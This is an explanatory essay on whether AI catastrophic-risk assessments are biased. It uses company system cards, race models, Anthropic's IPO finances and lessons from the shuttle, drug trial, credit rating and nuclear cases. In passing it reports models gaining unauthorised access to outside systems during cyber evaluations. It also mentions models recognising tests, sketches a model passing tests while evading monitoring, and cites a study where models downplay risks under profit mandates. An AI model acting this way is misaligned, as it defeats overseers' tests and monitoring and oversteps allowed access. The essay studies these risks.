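# Bias in AI risk assessments: institutional optimism, financial incentives and underestimated feedback loops

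## What does it mean to say that an AI risk assessment is biased?

An AI risk assessment is a stated judgement of how likely or severe some harm from AI is. Companies that build AI publish such judgements about their own products, academics collect them in surveys, and individual researchers announce them as personal probabilities. The dispute over bias mostly concerns catastrophic risk: mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, or extinction. Many people who build, study or forecast AI think assessments systematically underestimate these dangers because the assessors gain from going ahead with AI development, their organisations filter out concerns, and people are bad at anticipating a process that speeds itself up. Others think the assessments are too high, or that the numbers mean very little.

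### The kinds of assessment

The most detailed assessments come from the companies that develop the models. A system card is a document in which a company reports its tests of a model and judges the model's dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results on biology, hacking and other subjects. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, "is low".

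In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic bases its argument on eight claims and expresses the likelihood of most of them in words. It says models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. It considers severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely" and, if such misalignment exists, says the company is "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm. Readers may interpret these terms differently, with one taking "very unlikely" to mean one in twenty and another one in ten thousand. Under limitations, Anthropic also concedes that models may recognise that they are being tested more often than it believes.

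System cards also record a company's decisions about whether a model has reached the thresholds in its safety framework, the company's own rules on which measured capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Häggström (2025), describes the first version of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI tested a model in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It graded each area Low, Medium, High or Critical, took the highest grade as the model's overall level, and committed to rules on what it could do with a model at that level. By November 2026 OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger Mowshowitz,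 who reviews each new system card in detail.

A yes-or-no decision doesn't show how close a model is to the threshold. To decide whether a model has crossed its threshold for automated research, Anthropic asks, among other things, whether AI has brought a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development. In November it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. A few days earlier METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had estimated the speed-up inside the company with a closely related model at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the company's "low" rating for misalignment risk but rejects its decision on automated research outright.

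The baseline can also change. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* documents that companies increasingly assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some existing situation. Some frameworks now let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. A company that reports a low marginal risk has judged only what one more model adds, not how dangerous all the models are together.

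Surveys and personal probabilities come with far less of the reasoning behind them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes, including extinction, from AI that surpasses humans above 10%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also put the chance that AI kills humans within the next decade above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). People in the field call such a figure a "p(doom)". Two veterans of environmental debates dismiss the practice in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, arguing that the useful work is examining the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" claims.

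### Bias, random error and misstatement

Bias is error that consistently goes in one direction, so an assessment can be wrong without being biased. One can write an estimate as the true risk, plus a bias *b* that the assessors share, plus a random error *e* that varies between assessors and averages zero. Averaging the estimates of *n* assessors whose random errors are independent reduces the typical random error by a factor of √*n* but does not change *b*.

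Suppose the true chance of some accident is 10%. If four assessors estimate it at 4, 7, 13 and 16%, each is wrong but their average is right. If they instead estimate 2, 3, 4 and 7%, their average is 4%, and adding a hundred assessors with the same bias would not correct it. Anyone who relies on pooled expert opinion should therefore worry much more about bias than about disagreement.

Biased assessors believe the estimates they publish, whereas someone who believes a risk is 20% and publishes 2% is lying. By bias, critics usually mean motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want by searching for evidence and weighing it unevenly, usually without noticing. Bengio and colleagues rely on a 1990 account by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who held that people cannot believe whatever they please, but have to assemble a justification that looks reasonable to them. If she is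 right, motivated reasoning can affect conclusions most where the evidence is thin and open to argument, as it is for AI catastrophe.

An assessment can be biased without anyone having a motive to distort it. One cause is a selection effect, which arises when people's views affect who gets counted. In a company of ten where nine people put the risk at 5% and one puts it at 50%, the average is 9.5%. If the person who said 50% resigns, the average falls to 5% even though nobody has changed their mind. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". One of his colleagues then put the odds of extinction above 10%, so at least one worried person remained at the company.

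Test methods can also bias an assessment by making a model look weaker than it is, even if the tester has no stake in the result. Testers have to work to bring out a model's abilities, and *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* lists ways in which they fall short: they leave out crucial tools, or the model stops too early or gets the answer's format wrong. Häggström adds that no finite set of tests can cover the situations a model will meet in use, and that people tend to keep discovering new abilities in leading models for months after release.

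### Belief, statement and decision

Critics of AI companies often fail to distinguish between what people believe about the risk, what they say about it and what they do. A company may judge the risk correctly and take it anyway. In that case the fault lies in its incentives, and a better assessment would not fix it.

Häggström opens with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver has the odds right. Häggström thinks the leading AI companies are making a similar offer to the whole world, and he asks why. The natural guess is that their leaders do not know about the danger, and he calls this guess "untenable". Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in 2023 of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a public statement on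 extinction risk in May of that year, and Amodei has even put a number on it. Häggström, who admits that guessing at other people's psychology is "fraught", proposes four explanations instead:

- the thought that if we do not build it, someone else will;
- the belief inside a company that humanity is better off if this company builds superintelligence before the others do (OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, he recounts, and Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI);
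- a "macho" company culture of "we can handle it" about solving the alignment problem in time;
- short-term company and market incentives.

Of the four reasons considered here for building risky AI, only the "we can handle it" culture is plainly an error in assessing risk. The belief that one's own company would be the safest winner may also involve an error, since it rests on a flattering comparison with rivals. But someone who estimates the risk correctly can still give in to market pressure, or to the thought that others would build the system anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many AI firms, the most salient threat to survival is probably falling behind competitors. Liability for a rare catastrophe matters less to them, however much the catastrophe would harm everyone else.

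How much risk to tolerate is a separate judgement from how much risk there is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and gave his own as 2%. Two people with limits of 2% and one in a million can agree exactly on the risk and still disagree about whether to proceed. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If each release carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

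Admitting uncertainty in a risk assessment does not settle whether to go ahead. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, three Manhattan Project physicists reported that they thought the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but called further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which said that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources on its own, and that the risks needed more research. OpenAI released the model.

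Researchers can measure judgement and decision separately, at least in language models. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) gave models the same evidence under different business instructions. The models' severity ratings changed under a profit mandate, which would not have happened if the mandate had moved only the threshold for acting. The models found reasons to dismiss concerns even under a mandate that included a warning that missing a genuine risk was costly. The experiment cannot show how large the effect is in executives, but researchers could run the same design on people.

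What people say is harder to interpret, because they choose their words for an audience. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, made public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the organisation share the concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in the section on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

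An IPO filing can list many risks and still play down the danger, because listing a risk doesn't mean predicting that it will happen. Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else.

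A charge of bias has to compare estimates of the same risk. In its system card, Anthropic calls the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the models it has already built "low". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the risk from AI in general at 10 to 25%. Its lawyers warn investors that AI "could" pose existential risks. These statements need not conflict, because the first two cover different risks and the third gives no probability.

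### The argument in steps

The case that assessments are too low has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People who assess AI risk often gain if the work goes ahead, and their interests bend their judgement downward.
2. Organisations pass on reassuring judgements more readily than worrying ones.
3. AI is starting to speed up AI research, and people underestimate processes that speed themselves up.
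4. Therefore published estimates of catastrophic risk are too low.

The interest in the first premise need not be financial. Bengio and colleagues treat the profit incentive, national rivalry and motivated reasoning as separate pressures, and trace motivated reasoning to self-image and the desire for power as well as to finance. General management research supports the second premise. According to the literature reviewed in *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), once an organisation has made a decision, its managers tend to fit weak bad news into the existing story and amplify good news. Better data does not correct this tendency as long as managers have an incentive to interpret the data favourably.

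The third premise concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. In a filing quoted in Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*, Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence on the pace of this acceleration comes from "lagging indicators" and that its ability to forecast or measure it is "limited". An indicator that runs six months late causes little error while the pace is steady, but its reading is always too low when the pace is rising. Unlike the first two premises, this one applies equally to assessors with nothing to gain, so switching to independent assessors would not remove the error.

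The conclusion does not follow from the premises, because they give the direction of a bias but not its size, and other pressures push risk estimates upward. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and worried people are more likely than others to study AI risk. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk: a deleted excerpt*, an earlier statement of the argument cut from a research agenda, acknowledges that people may also overestimate technological risks. It dismisses this possibility because AI researchers are well funded and generally optimistic, but that is a guess about which pressure is stronger. It is easy to propose motives for error in either direction, and having such a motive does not make someone wrong, so the estimates themselves have to be tested.

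### Testing estimates of something that has not happened

The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It should rain on about one in ten of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain. If it rains on three in ten, her estimates are too low, and we can tell that without knowing her motives.

No AI catastrophe has occurred, so there are no cases to count. There are no recorded cases of even much smaller AI disasters. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of AI-enabled terrorism for Harvard's Kennedy School, defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Harvard Gazette, October 2026) still discusses acting before the first such event.

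Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about which risk assessment is more accurate. Suppose one assessor gives catastrophe a 1% chance over a decade and another gives it 20%, and the decade passes safely. The first assessor gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 80%, so an observer who initially trusted them equally should now favor the first by only 55 to 45. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to compare the assessments after it happened.

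Researchers therefore rely on four indirect tests. One is to look at comparable industries where people who stood to gain judged a risk and the outcome is now known, though writers may pick the industries that ended badly. Another is to check AI companies' nearer-term safety claims, such as that a test environment is sealed or that a safeguard holds, which can prove false within months. According to Mills, Anthropic has disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. However, Kumari observes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing stays inside the companies, which limits what outsiders can check.

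Forecasts that have already resolved can be used to check calibration, but most of them were about how fast AI capabilities would advance. They are relevant to catastrophic risk only to the extent that faster progress means more danger. The remaining test is to compare the estimates of people with different interests, such as company staff, academics and professional forecasters. If financial interests bias judgement, people with more money at stake should give lower risk estimates. But these groups also differ in other ways. An employee of an AI company has more to gain than an outside forecaster, and has also seen more of the models.

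## What happened in other industries when those who stood to gain judged the risk?

Space flight, medicine, mortgage finance and nuclear power have records of outcomes, so researchers can compare what people in those industries expected with what happened. In all four, some of the people who judged a product's safety or quality stood to gain if it went ahead. Their judgements were usually too favourable, but money was not always the main reason, and the size of the error varied enormously.

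### The space shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared estimates of the chance that a flight would end with the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

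NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two vehicles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two in 135 flights was about 39% under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

The managers had data that suggested a higher risk. NASA's range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair failure rate for mature rockets and believed that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. Because the shuttle had a crew, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

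Feynman also showed how the agency's standards slipped. The rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets were not designed to erode, but on an earlier flight hot gas had eroded a third of one seal's radius. An experiment had shown that a seal failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge still stands, but its design has failed and it has no safety factor.

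The main engines had a similar history. To certify an engine for a given running time, NASA originally required two sample engines to run twice that long without failure. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full power, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest crack. It then stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had yet failed.

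The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people in an organisation come to treat a departure from its design as normal when nothing terrible follows. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* quoted Feynman as saying that the disaster had come after "warning after warning after warning". Each warning had come from a flight that succeeded, and officials cited those successes as evidence of safety.

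Feynman suggested two motives for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they barely communicated with their own engineers. Estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail are evidence against a purely financial explanation. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, while their managers said 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, said 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. The consultant was the most pessimistic, as one would expect if interests affect estimates, but NASA's engineers and managers depended on the same budget and still differed by a factor of more than 300.

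The shuttle's software is better evidence that organisation mattered most. A separate group tested each program as if it were a customer, took an adversarial attitude towards the developers, and treated any error found at that stage as very serious. Feynman found no sign there of the "gradually fooling oneself" that he had seen with the boosters and engines. The software teams worked for the same agency under the same pressure to save money, and managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests. Their procedures protected them from fooling themselves, at least up to 1986.

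### Drug and device trials

Companies pay for many of the clinical trials that determine whether doctors use their products. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 40 in 100 studies with other funding find that a product works, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 51 in 100 sponsored studies do.

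Sloppy methods do not explain the gap. Reviewers of medical research use a standard checklist of things that can bias a trial, such as whether researchers could predict which patient would get which treatment. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of these items, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received the treatment. They concluded that there is an industry bias that the checklist does not detect.

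Some of the bias probably enters before the trial begins. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the reviewers listed the framing of questions and the design of the study among the ways a sponsor can influence the outcome. For example, a company can run a trial perfectly and still get a flattering answer if it tests its new drug against too low a dose of an old one. Bias can also enter at the end, through "spin" in the conclusions, which agreed with the results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies, with a ratio of 0.83.

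One innocent explanation for part of the difference is that companies may mostly pay for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. Such trials would succeed more often even without bias. But this would not explain why the conclusions of company-funded trials stray further from their results. The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, went too far when she called the evidence "definitive", because the review grades the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

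Money is the best explanation here, since the review compared studies by who paid for them. The effect is modest, though, and mostly concerns benefits. Only four papers compared findings about harm, which is closer to what a risk assessment does. Their pooled ratio was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might report harms more or less favourably than other studies. The review therefore does not prove that companies underestimate the dangers of their products.

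The finding about checklists matters for AI because a company that follows every accepted testing practice may still choose questions that its model is likely to answer well. An outside reader who checks only the quality of the tests will not notice.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments. They divided each bundle into slices, called tranches, so that losses fell on the lowest slice first. Agencies such as Standard & Poor's graded each slice, with AAA for the safest and grades such as AA, A and BBB below it. The issuer chose and paid the agency, much as factories in the Indian state of Gujarat once chose and paid their own pollution auditors. An agency with stricter standards risked losing business.

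*The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) compares the default rates that agency staff had built into a rating program with the actual rates for subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007. These securities were backed by loans to less creditworthy borrowers.

| Rating | Three-year default rate assumed in June 2006 | Actual default rate by July 2009 |
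|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

The AAA slices mostly avoided default but lost much of their value. Heitfield (2017) reports that by mid-2008 investors were trading AAA mortgage securities issued in 2007 at half their face value. Standard & Poor's later downgraded $660 billion of $2.5 trillion in such securities.

There is good evidence that commercial pressure distorted credit ratings. Griffin and Tang studied 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities built from other debts, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*. The slices that an agency rated AAA were on average 12.1% larger than its own model implied. The further the agency went beyond the model's figure, the worse the CDO later performed, so it would have done better to follow its model. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009)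 adds that slices rated by a single agency were more likely to be downgraded, which would happen if issuers shopped around for the highest rating. But more than 80% of slices had ratings from two or three agencies, so shopping cannot account for most of the failures.

MacKenzie doubts that slipping standards explain an error this large. He cites an analysis that controlled for loan quality and found that the share of a typical security rated below AAA fell by about a fifth between mid-2005 and mid-2007, equivalent to a fall from roughly 24% to 19%. The actual default rates were between 12 and more than 300 times the assumed ones. Griffin and Tang suggest that the agency's leniency played a bigger role. They calculate that the average AAA rating would have been a BBB if the agency had applied its model and standards strictly. But a BBB rating also stood for a small risk, which was below half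 a percent for mortgage securities in the rating program.

The model was wrong in two ways. Mortgage securities had a short history with few defaults, so its designers scaled default rates from company debt to fit. They also got correlation wrong, the tendency of loans to default together. Two loans that each have a 5% chance of default will both default once in 400 cases if they are independent, but once in 20 if the same fall in house prices would cause both defaults.

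This second mistake did the most damage in CDOs built out of slices of mortgage securities. In each agency, one group rated the mortgage securities and another rated the CDOs, taking the first group's grades as given. The usual method assumed a correlation of about 0.3 between the slices. Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency calculated the correlation from the underlying mortgages, as "a case of intellectual curiosity", and got about 0.8. They never wrote up the result, because these CDOs were not their responsibility and they knew their method was crude.

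MacKenzie compared this with how the same agencies rated CDOs made from slices of other CDOs that held company debt. A single group handled both layers, so it analyzed the individual companies and noticed when the same one appeared several times. The agencies could earn fees on these products too, but the stricter analysis made them less profitable to build, and the market for them stayed small.

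The poor model therefore explains most of the error, and the division of work allowed it to stay in use. Financial incentives also displaced the people who would have checked. Traditional buyers of BBB slices had examined the loans carefully because they would bear the first serious losses. By 2005 and 2006, CDOs were buying about 90% of new BBB slices. The people who assembled CDOs "got to buy something," as one of MacKenzie's interviewees put it, because they earned their fees by completing deals.

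### Nuclear power

Nuclear engineers use a method called probabilistic risk assessment to calculate how often a reactor's core will be damaged. They list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the numbers. In an early example from 1966, General Electric divided a reactor into three major subsystems, each expected to fail once in 100 years. All three would have to fail to cause a catastrophe, so the company put the chance of one at one in a million per year.

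Reactor manufacturers, which need licences and customers, publish very low estimates of accident risk. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) quotes Areva's estimate of about 7 core-damage accidents per 10 million reactor-years for one design, and Westinghouse's estimate of about 5 for another. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.) By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years. At Areva's rate, they would be expected to have had about 0.01 accidents in that time, but Raju counts eight.

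The comparison is not quite fair, because Areva and Westinghouse were describing newer designs than the reactors that had accidents. Raju tried to allow for this by assuming that safety had improved exponentially over time, and still found it virtually impossible to reconcile the companies' figures with the accident record. But he was judging future reactors by past ones, so the result depends on how much one thinks the designs have changed.

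Estimates for plants already in operation are a better test. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report from the US nuclear regulator, gives recent calculated rates for American boiling-water reactors of 4 to 80 in a million per reactor-year. The observed rates in the studies it reviews range from about 100 to 2,000 in a million. The calculations are anywhere from about right to 500 times too low, depending on which ends of the two ranges one compares.

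Much of the spread in the observed rates comes from differences in what studies count. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011 after a single tsunami, and earlier accidents ranged from Chernobyl to the melting of 50 kilograms of fuel at a French plant. The table uses counts from Raju and from the studies that Siu and colleagues review.

| What counts as an accident | Accidents | Reactor-years per accident |
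|---|---|---|
| Core damage at any reactor ever connected to the grid, early prototypes included | 11 | 1,300 |
| Significant melting of fuel at a commercial reactor | 8 | 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 2,500 |
| Only the highest level on the international severity scale | 4 | 3,600 |
| The three highest levels, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 5,000 |

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a rate in the same range, at three to five events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Even the most lenient count in the table gives a rate hundreds of times higher than the manufacturers' figures.

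Siu and colleagues object to all such averages. Reactors differ in design, location and operating procedures, and engineers modify them after each accident, so a worldwide historical rate is a poor guide to the risk at a particular plant today. The objection is sound, but the regulator was also defending a method it relies on. One of its commissioners started the project in response to critics who had made this comparison after Fukushima. Siu and colleagues grant that a large gap between calculated and observed rates should prompt engineers to re-examine their models.

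Fukushima shows that the models are weak when a single event can cause many failures. The site had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, 12 of them would fail together about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. Treating such failures as independent, and so multiplying their probabilities, is the same mistake about correlation that the rating agencies made.

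A poor model best explains the nuclear error, but interests may have influenced how companies used its results. Raju argues that the industry knows its figures are unreliable, since it does not rely on them when it negotiates who would pay for an accident. If so, the published numbers partly reflect misstatement rather than bias. But *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, cites an admission of real misjudgement by the chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, who said that the industry was overconfident when it evaluated risk.

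### How well the comparison with AI holds

Three of these cases are famous because something went wrong, so they show that assessors with a stake in the outcome can be badly wrong, but not how often. For the drug review, Lundh and colleagues systematically searched the literature for comparisons, whatever their results, and found an effect of about a quarter to a third. That figure cannot be compared directly with the shuttle's thousandfold error in a probability, because the two measure different things, but it is a reason not to treat the shuttle as typical.

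Assessors have also erred towards caution, even in the nuclear industry. Engineers who carried out the first risk assessments had little data on the events that start accidents, such as a loss of outside power, so they relied on expert judgement. Siu and colleagues report that the experts estimated higher frequencies for these events than later statistics supported. For individual components such as pumps and valves, engineers had operating records, and their estimated failure rates generally agreed with experience. But they underestimated the chance that many safeguards would fail together. A general tendency to favour the employer would not produce this mix of results.

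The most important difference from AI is that these industries had repeated trials. NASA had data from thousands of rocket flights, and Feynman pointed out that if the true risk was not tiny, a reasonable number of flights would reveal it through near failures. Engineers also knew what a failure would look like, such as a burst seal or a melted core. AI catastrophe has no such record, and people disagree about how it would happen. With so little evidence, motivated reasoning can affect worried assessors as well as those who stand to gain, so these cases cannot show how much to adjust an AI company's risk estimate.

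The mistake of assuming that protections fail independently carries over to AI more easily, because it doesn't depend on a record of accidents. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because the model probably has no harmful aims, tests would reveal such aims if it had them, and monitoring would stop it from acting on them. If each of these protections has a one-in-ten chance of failing and the failures are independent, all three fail once in 1,000 cases. But a model that can tell when people are watching might use that ability both to pass the tests and to evade the monitoring. If those two protections always fail together, the chance of all three failing is one in 100.

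## How could money bend the judgement of AI companies and their staff?

A drug maker or rating agency that misjudges a risk can expect lawsuits and lost customers, but it cannot lose more than it owns. An AI catastrophe could do far more damage than the company responsible could pay for, so most of the harm would fall on people outside it. A company in this position may knowingly accept a risk that is too high for everyone else. Its staff may also come to believe that the risk is small, because a small risk would suit them.

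### When a company counts only its own losses

In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, the AI researcher Vojtěch Kovařík imagines a company with two options. It can go ahead with its AI, which has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing, or hold back and certainly lose 20% of its market share. A company is worth nothing to its shareholders if it goes bankrupt or if the world is destroyed, so a company that followed only its financial interests would treat bankruptcy and the destruction of the world as equally bad.

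If the company's value is proportional to its market share, it keeps 90% of that value on average by going ahead and 80% by holding back. It should therefore go ahead, and it should do so at any extinction risk below 20%. If it would lose only 5% of the market by holding back, it would accept risks up to 5%. The limit depends on how much market share the company would lose by holding back, not on how many people would die.

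Kovařík made the example deliberately unrealistic. A company's employees would also die in a catastrophe, and he supposes that every one of them might prefer to hold back. He lists ways the company could go ahead anyway, but he does not know how strong they are in practice, and he allows that the overall effect of life inside AI companies could even favour responsible behaviour. Everyone in the example also knows that the risk is 10%, so nobody is biased. But the company would make the same choice if its staff sincerely put the risk at 1%, whether it had hired people who already thought so or had changed its employees' minds.

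### Races between companies

Competition gives AI companies a reason to be less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking less care. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e*, called "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing to someone else.

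When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead, *d*, and the enmity between the teams, *e*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower has to set its own safety level just below *s* − *d* to overtake, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can go no higher than *d*/*e* if it wants to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If *e* is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

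Armstrong and his co-authors found that, in their model of an AI race, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. So can information about who is ahead, because a team that knows its rival is close behind also knows how much safety it must give up to stay in front. Enmity depends partly on what a company believes about its rivals. If it considers them reckless, it will mind losing to them more, and in the model it will then take less care itself.

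Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn published a newer model in 2026, summarised in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. They assume that companies place enormous value on being first to build AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks, and that unsafe development could end in catastrophe. Money and staff time spent on speed can't be used for safety. In their model, as more companies enter the race, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, which makes development faster and harm more likely.

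Companies in this model may continue to race even when they expect the race to do them more harm than good. Suppose a company values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −150, and its only rival will race whatever the company does. If the rival races alone, the chance of catastrophe is 40%, so staying out is worth −60. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 50% and each company has a 25% chance of winning safely, so racing is worth 25 − 75 = −50. The company would prefer that nobody raced, but because its rival will, it expects to lose less by racing too.

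In the model, if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Anthropic has not made such a commitment on its own. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's prospectus that it will accept outside evaluators even if others do not, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

Like Häggström's taxi driver, a company in either model can judge the risk correctly and take it anyway. But the models show how much a company would have to give up if it concluded that its work was too dangerous to continue, and that potential loss gives its staff a reason to avoid the conclusion.

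### What Anthropic and OpenAI have at stake

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, gives an idea of what slowing down might cost. The company's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.29 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, according to a Reuters report from a meeting with investors, published by CNA as *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion in first half* (2026).

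Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72.4 billion of this came mainly from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends a company $1 billion this way and the shares it could claim later become worth $5 billion, the company records a $4 billion loss because it now owes something more valuable, although it has paid out nothing. Most of Anthropic's loss therefore arose because the company had become more valuable. Its operating loss was $693 million, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) adds that the company made an operating profit of $1.6 billion on its own adjusted measure.

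The company has promised to spend far more than this on computing. IBTimes UK reports at least $265.6 billion in fixed or minimum payments up to June 2030, CNA reports at least $518 billion over a decade, and Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. These totals cover different periods and kinds of commitment. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. Anthropic expects the SpaceXAI contract to cost about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Three months of those payments would be more than half of its third-quarter revenue.

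Contracts like these make a pause expensive, because the company must keep paying even if it stops releasing models. But Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its stock-market listing brought in much more. It could afford to pause for some time, though its shareholders would probably object.

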